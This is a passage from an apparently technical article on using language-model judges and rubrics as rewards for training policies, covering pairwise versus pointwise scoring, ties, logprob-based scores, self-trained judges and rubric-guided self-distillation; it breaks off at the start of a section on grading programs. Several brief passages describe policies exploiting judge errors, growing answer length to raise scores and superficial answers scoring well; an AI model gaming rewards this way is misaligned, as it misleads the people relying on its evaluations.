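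A ranking doesn't show how much better one answer is than another. Zhang and colleagues turned ranks into evenly spaced rewards, so the top-ranked of eight rollouts always received 1 and the bottom-ranked 0. If all eight are equally good, the policy still gets a full-strength update, and noise in the judge's ranking determines its direction.

A ranking also only compares answers within the current group. Yang and colleagues, who also used knockout tournaments, warn that a tournament reward can't show whether training has converged, because each rollout's opponents keep changing. A pairwise judge also can't score a single answer, because it needs another answer to compare it with.

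Yang and colleagues compared pairwise and pointwise rewards by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write research reports, using the same judge and rubrics for both. When the judge compared all 28 pairs in each group of eight reports, the policy scored 46.3 on Deep Research Bench, a test of long reports, after one pass through the data. The best of five methods that scored each report separately reached 42.8. Replacing the full set of comparisons with three randomly drawn knockout tournaments, which took 21 comparisons per group, raised the score to 52.3.

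These results come from single training runs, and adding a fourth knockout lowered the score to 46.3, so chance may explain much of the difference. After the second pass, one pointwise method had caught up with all-pairs comparison, scoring 50.7 against 50.6. On a medical benchmark, the best pointwise method was only two points behind the best tournament.

### Scores that tie

Pointwise scoring avoids the cost of comparisons, but it often gives several rollouts the same score. The museum rubric's weights of 5, 3 and 2 allow only seven different totals. An answer that meets only the first criterion ties with one that meets only the other two.

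*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, a study from September 2026, gives an example of eight rollouts in which six receive a reward of 0.8, one receives 0.6 and one receives 0. The six equal rewards produce ties in 15 of the 28 pairs, or 53.6%. GRPO assigns each of those six rollouts an advantage of about 0.47, and assigns the other two −0.28 and −2.56. Training therefore discourages the worst answer but cannot favour the best of the six. If all eight had scored 0.8, the policy would have learned nothing from the group.

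The study tested whether the way a developer questions the judge affects ties, accuracy and the trained policy. It used GRPO to train two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, on the medical and scientific rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the larger GPT-OSS-20B. By default, the judge received one criterion per call, wrote a critique and then answered true or false.

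The researchers changed one part of this procedure at a time. They asked for a rating from 0 to 10 instead of true or false, asked for the verdict before the critique, left out the critique, or put all the criteria in one call. GPT-OSS-120B then graded the trained policies on four test sets. To measure the judges' accuracy, the researchers compared their verdicts on fixed answers from training with the combined verdicts of GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

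| Change from the default | Trained policy | Judge's accuracy | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings, Qwen2.5-3B judge | better in 3 of 8 tests | higher in 3 of 4 settings | fewer in 4 of 4 |
| Ratings, GPT-OSS-20B judge | better in 7 of 8 | lower in 4 of 4 | fewer in 4 of 4 |
| Verdict before critique | better in 12 of 16 | best of the three formats in 5 of 8 | more in 6 of 8 |
| All criteria in one call | better in 6 of 16 | lower in 7 of 8 | more in 7 of 8 |

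The judge's accuracy did not reliably predict the quality of the trained policy. Putting all the criteria in one call usually lowered both accuracy and policy quality. But GPT-OSS-20B's ratings usually produced better policies than its true-or-false verdicts, even though the ratings were less accurate. The smaller judge showed the opposite pattern, with ratings that were mostly more accurate than its verdicts but usually produced worse policies.

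How accuracy is measured may explain part of this. A true-or-false verdict is scored as either right or wrong, whereas a rating loses a tenth of a mark for each point it differs from the three stronger models' average rating, so the two accuracy figures are not strictly comparable.

The researchers think ratings work well because they give finer rewards, but ties can't explain all the results, since asking for the verdict before the critique usually produced both more ties and better policies. They suggest that a bad critique can lead a weak judge to the wrong verdict. In one medical setting, removing GPT-OSS-20B's critique raised the share of groups with identical rewards from 6.2% to 38.8% in the first 80 steps, yet the policy scored as well on both medical test sets as it did with the default procedure.

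The effects were also small. Ratings from GPT-OSS-20B raised the policies' scores by an average of 1.1 points out of 100. Replacing the smaller judge with GPT-OSS-20B under the default procedure gave the same average gain. A developer choosing a judge should therefore test the form of the verdict along with the model, preferably by training a small policy with each combination.

### Reading a finer score from probabilities

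A judge that answers "yes" has usually given "no" some probability too. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes how to turn this into a score:

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)),

where P(yes) is the total probability of all the tokens that would count as a yes, and P(no) the total for those that would count as a no. If the judge's score is 0.95 for one answer and 0.55 for another, a plain verdict would be "yes" for both, but the formula separates them. For ratings, the equivalent is the probability-weighted mean that Lee and colleagues used. *TrustJudge* (2025) proves that two answers can get the same most likely rating even when the judge's probabilities for them differ.

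The extra information improves judgments. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, using the weighted mean instead of the most likely rating raised the score of Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight judge, from 0.698 to 0.744 on RewardBench 2. On another benchmark, the judge's agreement with people rose from 60.4% to 62.7%, although its rank correlation with them fell slightly.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that single ratings do worse than averages because they produce ties. Widening the scale from 9 levels to 99 removed many ties for most methods of choosing a single rating, but not for the method that takes the judge's most likely rating.

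These methods need the judge's token probabilities (logprobs), which hosted models increasingly withhold. Google added logprobs to its Vertex AI cloud platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reports that those two models return no logprobs, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still does. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, another developer reports that requests to two preview models worked until the day of the post, then returned an error.

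OpenAI's models don't provide probabilities when they reason. In a test described in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, GPT-5.4 returned the 20 most probable tokens with reasoning turned off, but the same request failed with GPT-5.4 mini. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a thread from January 2026, a developer reports that both models returned an empty list instead of probabilities when asked to answer in a fixed JSON format, which grading software often needs. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide to calling Claude through OpenAI's software, states that Claude called this way ignores requests for probabilities and always returns an empty field.

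With an OpenAI judge, a developer has to choose between letting the model reason and reading its probabilities. This choice matters on difficult criteria, where reasoning made GPT-4.1 more accurate in tests by Pan, Lin and colleagues. Decision models such as JEV avoid the problem because they are designed to return probabilities.

Averaging repeated verdicts is a coarser substitute. Eight yes-or-no verdicts can produce only nine different averages, at eight times the number of calls.

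### Hosting the judge

A developer who runs an open-weight judge can read all its probabilities, keep one version for the whole run and avoid rate limits. But the judge then takes up processors that the policy could use. A model with 72 billion parameters takes up 144 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter, so its weights alone need at least two 80-gigabyte processors.

Yang and colleagues hosted a judge of this size, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and ran their experiments on eight Nvidia H800 processors. The first pass through the data took:

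| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, average of five methods | 8, or more with one call per criterion | 11.5 hours |
| One knockout | 7 | 59.7 hours |
| Three knockouts | 21 | 67.8 hours |
| Four knockouts | 28 | 73.1 hours |
| All pairs | 28 | 88.6 hours |

The number of calls explains only part of the difference. One knockout needed fewer calls than separate scoring but took five times as long, while each further knockout added only three to five hours. In each comparison the judge reads two long reports at once, and a knockout can't start its next round until the last one has finished. Yang and colleagues do not report how they divided the processors between judge and policy, so the table doesn't show how much faster training would have been with a hosted judge. It does show that a judge can use a lot of processor time even when the developer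 pays no fees per call.

A smaller judge, such as Gemma 4 26B, takes fewer resources away from training. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen copy of the starting policy as the judge, so the judge stays the same throughout the run and is no larger than the policy.

One method of assigning rewards needs the judge's weights, so it can't use a hosted judge that returns only text. It calculates how strongly each token of an answer affected the probability of the judge's verdict, then divides the reward among the tokens in proportion. With this method, Llama 3.1 8B scored 68.9 on a benchmark of research questions, compared with 65.9 when every token in an answer shared the same reward.

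### Choosing the best of many answers

Reward models are also useful after training, commonly for best-of-N selection, in which the policy writes N answers and the reward model picks one. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* tested this with GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B as judges. Choosing from four answers improved the score by an average of 7.8 points over a single answer, and choosing from 40 improved it by 17.2 points.

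Those gains depended on a ready-made rubric for every question. The model that graded the chosen answers used the same rubric, so the improvement may look smaller to a reader with different priorities. In a product, a rubric writer would have to produce criteria for the user's question, and the judge would then grade 40 answers while the user waited. Ties also matter, because the selector in the study took the earliest of the top-scoring answers.

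Beam search is even more demanding for a judge, which has to score unfinished answers so that the policy can continue the most promising ones. The largest search in the study had 20 continuations per step and up to 30 steps, or as many as 600 judgments for one question. Beam search helped in most settings, but Llama 3.1 8B scored lower on science questions with it (51.0 or 54.8, depending on the judge) than when answering them directly (55.1).

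A judge can explain what is wrong with an answer, which gives it one advantage over a fitted reward model that returns only a number. In the same study, one round of written feedback from the judge improved the policies' revised answers in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points.

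## Can a developer train its own judge, and does that end the dependence?

A developer can train its own judge and use it in training runs without an outside provider. The developer then pays no fees per call, and nobody else can change or withdraw the model. But most such judges learned from rubrics, labels or reasoning that a stronger outside model produced, and the developer may need that model again to extend the judge to a new subject.

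### The standard recipe

Most projects start with pairs of answers that someone has already labelled to show which is better. A strong model, the teacher, writes or receives a rubric for each pair, reasons about the answers and gives a verdict. The developer discards cases where the verdict contradicts the label, then trains a smaller model, the student, to reproduce the teacher's text on the rest. The student is then a generative reward model that the developer can run without calling an outside model.

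Filtering out the teacher's mistakes can make the student more accurate than the teacher. However, the filter cannot detect correct verdicts that the teacher reached for a bad reason. If a teacher favours longer answers, it will be right whenever the longer answer is better, and those examples stay in the training data. The filter also removes many of the hardest cases, so the student trains on fewer of them.

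Prometheus, released in 2023, was an early judge of this kind. It learned from 100,000 pointwise examples with detailed rubrics, and Prometheus 2 added pairwise judging in 2024. *R3* (Anugraha, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared the 7-billion-parameter version of Prometheus 2 with newer judges. Prometheus 2 agreed with the reference scores more closely than any of them on the FeedbackBench benchmark, which the Prometheus researchers had created. But it reached only 55.0% on RM-Bench, a pairwise benchmark on which guessing scores 50%. A student can therefore do well on material like its training data and poorly elsewhere.

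### R3, step by step

Anugraha and colleagues wanted a judge that could apply any rubric, whether it was scoring one answer, comparing two or giving a yes-or-no verdict. They built the training data as follows:

1. They pooled over 4 million public examples of chat, reasoning and classification from 45 sources. Some sources contained only correct answers, so GPT-4.1 mini wrote wrong ones where the researchers could not take them from multiple-choice options.
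2. They selected 20,000 examples. To keep the selection varied, they grouped similar questions and picked examples that were typical of their group but unlike those already chosen.
3. They gave every example a rubric. They used templates for comparisons and yes-or-no tasks. For pointwise tasks they reused existing rubrics, and GPT-4.1 mini wrote the missing ones.
4. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with downloadable weights, judged each example and wrote out its reasoning. GPT-4.1 mini summarised any reasoning that made an example longer than 4,096 tokens.
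5. They discarded the examples on which DeepSeek-R1 disagreed with the known label, which left about 14,000.
6. They had Qwen3-4B, a small model, judge each remaining example five times without reasoning. Removing those it always got right left about 4,000 harder examples.

The researchers then trained several open-weight models on each of the two sets. With 14,000 examples, the results were:

| Judge | RM-Bench | RewardBench |
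|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 74.0% | 81.8% |
| R3, from Qwen3-4B | 80.6% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 81.5% | 88.7% |
| R3, from Qwen3-14B | 84.0% | 89.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 78.8% | 89.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 75.7% | 87.0% |
| o4-mini | 86.2% | 91.8% |

The larger R3 model beat its teacher on both benchmarks but did not beat OpenAI's o4-mini. Much of its accuracy came from its base model, Qwen3-14B, which had already beaten DeepSeek-R1 on RM-Bench without extra training. The smaller R3 model gained more from the extra training. None of the outside models in this table is a frontier model by late 2026 standards, so the comparison doesn't show how R3 would perform against the best judges now on sale.

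The teacher's reasoning was the most important outside input. The 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RM-Bench was 81.5% before training and 83.5% after training on the full data. With the same training method, accuracy was 76.3% when the researchers left out the rubrics and 71.2% when they left out the teacher's reasoning.

R3 was also useful for training a policy with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers and doesn't score new rollouts at each step. With a 14-billion-parameter R3 model as the judge, a small Llama policy's score on WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, rose from 15.7 to 23.5. A 49-billion-parameter judge produced almost the same result, 23.3. GPT-4.1 mini graded the final policies, but it was not fully independent because it had also written some of R3's rubrics.

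### A student that writes the rubrics too

R3 needs a rubric for every prompt, so a developer who uses it still needs a rubric writer. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained one student model to write rubrics and another to apply them. Both started from Qwen3-8B, and together they form a reward model called Rubric-RM.

For each pair of answers in the training data, GPT-4.1 mini received the prompt, both answers and the label. It wrote a rubric made up of "hard rules" for explicit requirements, such as a two-paragraph limit, and "principles" for general qualities that made the preferred answer better. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite then judged the pair using the rubric, and the researchers kept the rubric only if this verdict matched the label.

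The prompt for GPT-4.1 mini prohibited criteria that mentioned specific facts, names or topics. This made the rubrics more general, but a rubric for the sodium bicarbonate question could not state that the answer should recommend about 150 milliequivalents. It could only require an accurate dose, and the correct figure would have to come from the judge. The rubrics therefore can't give Rubric-RM the expertise they could give the judge used by Gunjal and colleagues.

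Training closed most of the gap between the student and its teachers. An untrained Qwen3-8B that wrote and applied its own rubrics scored an average of 58.9 across ten sets of comparisons, and the trained student, Rubric-RM, scored 68.5. Its teachers, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored 71.3 when they wrote and applied the rubrics themselves. Taking the majority verdict of five Rubric-RM judgments raised its score to 71.2.

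The gains depended on training data from the relevant field. On medical comparisons from HealthBench, a version of Rubric-RM trained on scientific and medical examples scored 68.3, compared with 51.8 for the untrained model. Liu and colleagues then used this version to choose between a policy's answers to medical questions, and trained the policy on those choices. The policy's HealthBench score rose from 21.6 to 23.8. The better of two other reward models raised it to 22.7, so improving the judge improved the policy only slightly.

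### Training the rubric writer and judge in turn

Training a student model to imitate its teacher does little to make it write better rubrics than the teacher. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Rubric-ARM, which uses preference labels to train the rubric writer and the judge beyond what they learned by imitation.

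The rubric writer and the judge first learn from synthetic rubrics and judgments, as in *OpenRubrics*. GRPO then trains them in turn. While the rubric writer stays fixed, the judge receives one reward for choosing the answer labelled as better and another for addressing every criterion in the required format. Then the judge stays fixed, and the writer receives a reward of 1 if its rubric leads the judge to choose the answer labelled as better, and 0 otherwise. The cycle repeats with new data.

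Training the writer and the judge alternately gives each a stable target. Suppose the writer produces a sensible criterion for the museum prompt, such as "names exactly five artefacts", but the judge miscounts and picks the wrong answer, so the writer loses its reward. If both models were changing at once, it would be even harder to tell whether the rubric or the judge caused the error.

Xu and colleagues analyse this by comparing the noise in the two models' updates. Let p be the probability that the judge picks the labelled answer with a given rubric, and let u be the gradient that determines the direction of a model's update. The variances of the updates are:

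judge, with a fixed rubric: p(1 − p)‖u_judge‖²

rubric writer: average of p(1 − p)‖u_writer‖² + variance of p·u_writer across rubrics

The factor p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 when the judge is guessing to 0.09 when it is right 90% of the time, so a more accurate judge gives the writer a clearer signal. The last term comes from the writer trying different rubrics, and it is zero when the rubric is fixed. The researchers prove that the writer's updates are noisier than the judge's if the writer's gradients are large enough relative to the judge's. They therefore train the judge first in each cycle.

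Reversing the order lowered the average score from 74.8 to 72.4. This supports training the judge first, but about three-quarters of the drop came from one of the ten test sets, which checks whether answers follow precise instructions. The experiment compared only two orders of alternation, so it does not show how much worse training both models at once would be.

The researchers report an average gain of 4.7% over Rubric-RM, by which they mean 4.7 points. Rubric-ARM scored 74.8 and Rubric-RM scored 70.1, slightly above the 68.5 originally reported for it. Rubric-ARM also beat the pair of GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which scored 71.3, but not the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 78.5. On comparisons of creative and professional writing, which neither system had trained on, Rubric-ARM scored 63.2 and Rubric-RM scored 60.3.

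Rewards from the judge also produced a better policy than rewards from RM-R1, an existing open-weight judge. Xu and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, comparing each rollout with a single anchor, as in *ArenaRL*, in both orders. A rollout earned 1 for winning both comparisons, 0.5 for winning one and 0 for losing both. The policy's average score on instruction-following and general chat rose from 46.8 to 55.4 with this judge and to 52.3 with RM-R1.

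This scheme works well with GRPO because Rubric-ARM's rubric writer takes only the prompt as input, so all the rollouts in a group can share one rubric. A group of 16 rollouts then needs 32 judgments. But the reward has only three possible values, so ties will be common.

### Replacing the hosted teacher

R3 and Rubric-RM both relied on commercial models for part of their training data. Two later projects suggest that this isn't necessary.

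*CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, as the only teacher. The teacher first analysed both answers on the dimensions relevant to the prompt, quoting passages as evidence, and then wrote a short rubric to explain the difference. In one example, the longer of two executive summaries stopped mid-sentence. The same base model without a rubric preferred that summary as more thorough, but CDRRM's rubric required a complete answer without unrequested headings, which led to the right choice.

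Most of the improvement came from the rubrics, not from training the judge. With no rubric, an untrained Qwen3-8B judge averaged 76.4% on three benchmarks. With rubrics from CDRRM's trained writer, it reached 85.8%, and training the judge as well raised this only to 87.0%. The writer was trained on 3,000 examples, and a version trained on 1,000 did almost as well. At that scale, a developer could rent hardware for a short time to run an open-weight teacher, and then do without the teacher.

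CDRRM is harder to use as a training reward than Rubric-ARM because its rubric writer reads both answers before writing, so each pair needs its own rubric. Comparing every pair in a group of 16 rollouts would take 120 rubrics. Liu and colleagues tested CDRRM only on fixed pairs and left policy training for future work.

*RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, October 2026) goes further and needs no outside model to write the reasoning. The researchers trained three copies of a small open-weight model with GRPO, one to judge mathematics, one code and one safety, using labelled pairs and a reward for the correct verdict. These copies then became the teachers for a fourth copy, the student.

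The student learns by on-policy distillation, which means that it writes its own critiques and the teachers correct them. For each token the student writes, the relevant teacher supplies the probability it would have given that token. The training signal is

log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability),

with a cap on its size. If the student gave a word a probability of 0.2 and the teacher would have given it 0.4, the signal is about +0.69, and training makes the word more likely. If the teacher would have given it 0.05, the signal is about −1.39. In ordinary GRPO, every token in a critique shares one reward for the final verdict, so a student can't learn from the reward which step of its reasoning was wrong.

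The method combined the three skills better than training one model on all the data at once. On the mathematics and code questions in JudgeBench, a judge trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mixed data scored 57.8%, no better than the untrained model's 57.9%. The RM-OPD student scored 69.3%, almost the same as the specialist teachers at 69.7%.

This approach doesn't yet help much with the open-ended tasks for which developers most often use outside judges. On ordinary chat comparisons, training raised the score of a student based on another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, from 59.4% to 61.0%. On one set of creative-writing comparisons, the student did worse than the judge trained on mixed data. A developer could train another teacher for writing, but would need reliable labels to do so.

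A hosted judge that returns only text can't serve as the teacher in this method, because training requires the teacher's probability for every token the student writes. In Su and colleagues' version, both models must also split text into the same tokens.

### What still comes from outside

Every system here still uses labels or weights that came from somewhere else:

| System | Labels | Rubrics | Reasoning | Base weights |
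|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3 | Public datasets | Existing rubrics, templates and GPT-4.1 mini | DeepSeek-R1, with summaries by GPT-4.1 mini | Qwen, Phi-4 or a DeepSeek-distilled Qwen |
| Rubric-RM | Public datasets, open reward models and programs | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Qwen3 |
| Rubric-ARM | OpenRubrics data | Synthetic rubrics at first, then its own | Synthetic judgments at first, then its own | Qwen3 |
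| CDRRM | OpenRubrics data | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3 |
| RM-OPD | Public datasets | None for individual prompts | Copies of its own base model | Qwen2.5 or a DeepSeek-distilled Qwen |

The labels hide some of the dependence. R3 and OpenRubrics both draw on UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 scored the answers. Liu and colleagues describe the labels in OpenRubrics as human, but for the UltraFeedback pairs they took the answers that GPT-4 scored highest and lowest. On those pairs, the filter checks whether one language model agrees with another, not with a person, so it would keep an error that both models make.

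A judge can also inherit an outside model's influence through its base weights. RM-OPD needed no outside model to write critiques, but one of its two starting points, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

These inputs carry less risk than a live connection to a provider, because nobody can withdraw weights or data that a developer has already downloaded. But a developer who generates new data with a commercial teacher model still has to comply with the provider's ban on training competing models.

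### Fees, versions and return visits

A developer that owns its judge stops paying running fees but has to pay for training and hosting. For R3, DeepSeek-R1 had to judge 20,000 examples, about a fiftieth of the number of calls in one medical run by Rezaei and colleagues. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 24 hours of training on eight Nvidia H200 processors for a 14-billion-parameter judge. At $4 an hour per processor, that comes to about $770, compared with $12,200 in fees for one medical run with GPT-6 Astra. The estimate leaves out the cost of making the training data and of failed experiments.

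A trained judge also keeps working after its teacher is retired. Existing copies of R3 and Rubric-RM will give the same judgments after OpenAI shuts down GPT-4.1 mini. Developers will still have the published rubrics, but they won't be able to get new ones from the same teacher.

Qian and colleagues at Amazon trained their judge on discussions among a panel of larger models with 260 billion parameters in total. The judge writes out a similar discussion between several imaginary speakers before it gives a verdict. It scored 91.3% on RewardBench, compared with 94.5% for the panel, and took about half as long.

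To adapt the judge to a new subject, the researchers collect a few hundred labelled examples and run the panel on them again. This raised the RewardBench score to 93.3%. They acknowledge that the judge then depends on the panel during adaptation, and suggest that the trained judge might be able to write the new discussions itself. A developer would therefore need the panel only occasionally and for small amounts of data, but would have to find a replacement if the panel became unavailable.

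A developer who mainly wants a judge that stays the same can also use an open-weight model without training it further. *Many Voices, One Reward* describes policy training in which GPT-4o wrote rubrics for 2,000 prompts from five points of view, such as a user's and an expert's. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model with no extra training, then graded the rollouts. Writing the rubrics took about 10,000 calls to GPT-4o, all of which could be made before policy training began.

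### Do the teacher's biases pass to the student?

A student is likely to inherit some of its teacher's biases, because it learns to reproduce the teacher's reasoning and the filter keeps bad reasoning that happens to reach the right verdict. The Decider learned partly from GPT-5.6 Sol's labels, which may explain the confident errors it shared with LLM judges.

A student can also inherit omissions. *Many Voices, One Reward* gives the example of a request to analyse every company listed on the NASDAQ. A rubric written from a single point of view rewarded an answer for covering every company but had no criterion for admitting that the task was impractical, so a brief, superficial overview could score well. A student that learned from many such rubrics would probably leave out the same kind of criterion.

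The results for R3 are evidence that student models do not simply inherit their teacher's bias. RM-Bench includes a hard set of pairs in which the worse answer has the more impressive style. The teacher, DeepSeek-R1, chose correctly on 67.3% of them. The students that started from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B scored below 65% before training and above 71% afterwards. They would not have outscored the teacher on this test if they had simply copied its bias towards style. Filtering by label probably helped, since it removed cases in which the teacher had wrongly preferred an elaborate answer.

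Rubric-ARM is another reason for optimism because its final stage rewards agreement with labels rather than resemblance to a teacher. This can correct a teacher's bias if the labels don't share it, but would reinforce the bias if the labels came from a model with the same preferences.

None of these experiments isolates the teacher's effect. A direct test would be to train copies of one base model on the same labelled pairs, with a different teacher for each copy, and check whether each student's errors resemble its own teacher's. Until someone does this, a developer should assume that some bias carries over and test the student against human labels from the intended task.

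### Can a frozen judge keep up with its policy?

A frozen judge may become less accurate as the policy changes, just as reward models fitted to preferences do. A student that writes a new rubric for each prompt may judge unfamiliar answers more accurately, but it can still misapply the rubric, and a policy can learn to exploit those mistakes.

The best evidence that a frozen judge can remain useful as the policy improves comes from Xu and colleagues. They ran three rounds of DPO in which the policy wrote new answers each time and the same version of Rubric-ARM chose between them. The policy's average score rose in every round. With Rubric-RM as the judge, repeated rounds also improved general chat, but the score on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, barely changed, from 79.5 after one round to 79.4. Rubric-ARM, the stronger judge, seems to have remained useful for longer.

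Three rounds are a short test, since the policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained against GPT-4o-mini began to decline only after 200 steps. Owning the judge would not have prevented the decline, because it did not come from a change in the judge.

In the GRPO results for Rubric-ARM, the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval rose by 22.7 points, from 33.5% to 56.2%, but by only 8.6 points after the benchmark's correction for length. Longer answers therefore probably account for much of the gain. The judge did not prevent this, even though its rubrics can include criteria for concision.

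The owner of a judge can respond by collecting recent rollouts, labelling pairs of them and training the judge further. The training may be quick. Qian and colleagues needed about five minutes to adapt their judge to each new subject with 200 to 500 examples. Getting reliable labels would take longer, particularly on open-ended tasks, where people often disagree about which rollout is better and a program can't check.

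## Can training do without judge calls?

A developer can train a policy on rubrics without any judge calls by showing the rubric to a frozen copy of the policy and training the policy to imitate that copy. In several tests, this worked about as well as training with a judge. A developer can also have a strong model write small grading programs once, then run those programs instead of the judge. The programs cost very little to run, but they miss much of what a language model can judge.

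### Learning from a copy that has seen the rubric

A model's answers score much higher when the model can read the rubric first. Rezaei and colleagues found that doing so raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on medical questions from 33% to 78%. Across four small Qwen models, the gain was 43 to 46 points on medical questions and 31 to 35 on scientific ones. Their method, Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation, tries to keep some of this gain when the rubric is no longer there. It works as follows:

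1. The developer makes two copies of the model. The teacher stays frozen, and the student is the policy being trained.
2. The student sees only the prompt and writes one answer.
3. The teacher sees the prompt, the rubric and the student's answer. It writes nothing, but calculates how probable it finds each possible next token at every point in that answer.
4. An update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

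The training questions came from a public dataset of about 110,000 questions with rubrics, described in *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). One question asks which disease results from a long-term lack of vitamin B1. Its rubric gives credit for naming a risk factor other than poor diet or alcoholism, such as dialysis. Suppose the student has written "People at risk include those on". The student might give "dialysis" a probability of 0.1 as the next word, while the teacher, with the rubric in its prompt, gives it 0.3. Training then makes the student more likely to write "dialysis" at that point.

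Let S be the student's probabilities for the next token and T the teacher's. The loss is

loss = average over all tokens in the answer of D(S, T),

where D(S, T) = ½ KL(S‖M) + ½ KL(T‖M), M = (S + T) / 2, and KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x)).

D is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. In the dialysis example, D is about 0.03 if the student and teacher assign the same relative odds to all the other words. A cap limits the effect of very large differences. As in RM-OPD, every token gets its own correction.

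For models that reason before answering, the researchers applied the loss only to the final answer, which improved scores by 2 to 4 points. The teachers had the rubric in their prompt, and more than 70% of their reasoning traces on medical questions referred to it, in phrases such as "that's criterion 2". A student trained on those traces could learn to cite criteria it has never seen.

### How it compares with a judge

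Rezaei and colleagues compared the method with GRPO, using gpt-4o-mini as the judge. Self-distillation needed one rollout per prompt instead of 16, and saved the million or more judge calls that each GRPO run required. GPT-5.4 graded the finished policies. The table gives the gain over the untrained model in points, first for GRPO and then for self-distillation:

| Base model | RubricHub medical | HealthBench | RubricHub science | ResearchQA |
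|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.6 / 8.0 | 4.7 / 4.3 | 2.5 / 2.4 | 11.3 / 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.4 / 11.9 | 9.4 / 6.6 | 3.9 / 3.5 | 9.7 / 8.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.3 / 7.5 | 3.4 / 0.0 | 3.4 / 3.8 | 1.5 / 2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0 / 7.9 | 1.8 / 2.6 | 1.7 / 4.3 | 1.7 / 3.2 |

The average gain on the two medical benchmarks was 6.1 points with self-distillation and 5.9 with GRPO. On the two science benchmarks, it was 4.9 and 4.5. Each method won eight of the sixteen comparisons. GRPO won seven of the eight with Qwen2.5 models, and self-distillation won seven of the eight with Qwen3 models. Without Qwen3-8B, GRPO would have the higher average gain on the medical benchmarks.

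Nearly all of these results come from single training runs. The researchers repeated one self-distillation run with three random seeds, and its best scores had a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. They therefore treat differences of less than a point as ties and describe the two methods as equal in quality.

A better judge changed the result in one domain. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on RubricHub science to 39.2, compared with 35.9 for self-distillation. On RubricHub medical, the two methods scored almost the same, at 36.7 and 36.8. Because GPT-OSS-120B has open weights, a developer who wants to avoid outside providers could use either method.

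Self-distillation did lead to fewer false claims than GRPO. GPT-5.4 extracted the factual claims from Qwen2.5-7B's answers to 300 HealthBench questions and checked them without searching the web. Answers contained about 5 false claims each before training. At the last checkpoint tested, they contained about 17 after GRPO with gpt-4o-mini and 9 after self-distillation. Both methods also made the answers longer, but GRPO lengthened them much more. A policy trained by self-distillation has no judge to exploit, though it can still learn errors from its teacher.

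### Two further tests

Bablani, Gupta and Chen (2026), in *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation*, tested a similar method at Apple, using HealthBench's physician-written rubrics. GPT-4.1 was both the judge for GRPO and the final grader, which should have favoured GRPO. Self-distillation still won with all three base models:

| Base model | Untrained | GRPO | Self-distillation, four versions |
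|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.9 | 19.3 | 20.3–21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.9 | 26.8 | 32.4–34.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.1 | 11.6 | 19.6–21.3 |

GRPO may have done badly here because of how it was set up. In a second test, the Apple team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 RubricHub science questions, and GRPO raised its ResearchQA score by only 0.2 points. Rezaei and colleagues gained 9.7 points with GRPO using the same base model and about 20 times as many questions, although their grader was different. The Apple results are therefore better evidence that self-distillation works with little data than that it beats a well-tuned judge.

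The experiments also show that the student has to write the answers itself. When Qwen2.5-7B trained on answers written by the teacher, its HealthBench score fell to 15.4 or lower.

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Reward Supervision* that self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's average on six science benchmarks from 65.9 to 70.6 when the teacher saw a rubric written for each question. When the teacher saw a rubric from a different, randomly chosen question, the average still reached 70.0, so most of the gain didn't depend on having the right rubric. The student may mainly learn general habits that any rubric encourages, such as covering a question thoroughly.

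This would fit the results of Rezaei and colleagues' method on RubricHub, where the student gained only about a fifth as much as the teacher on medical questions and a ninth as much on science questions. A rubric given to the teacher can contain the fact that a patient needs 150 milliequivalents of bicarbonate, but the student has to answer questions about other patients without a rubric.

A developer can also combine the two methods. *RISED* (2026), which trains AI agents, adds a self-distillation loss to the GRPO loss.

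### Programs that grade answers

Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026), in *Codifying the Judge*, describe PAJAMA, a system that replaces most or all judge calls with short Python programs. They made the programs for each dataset as follows:

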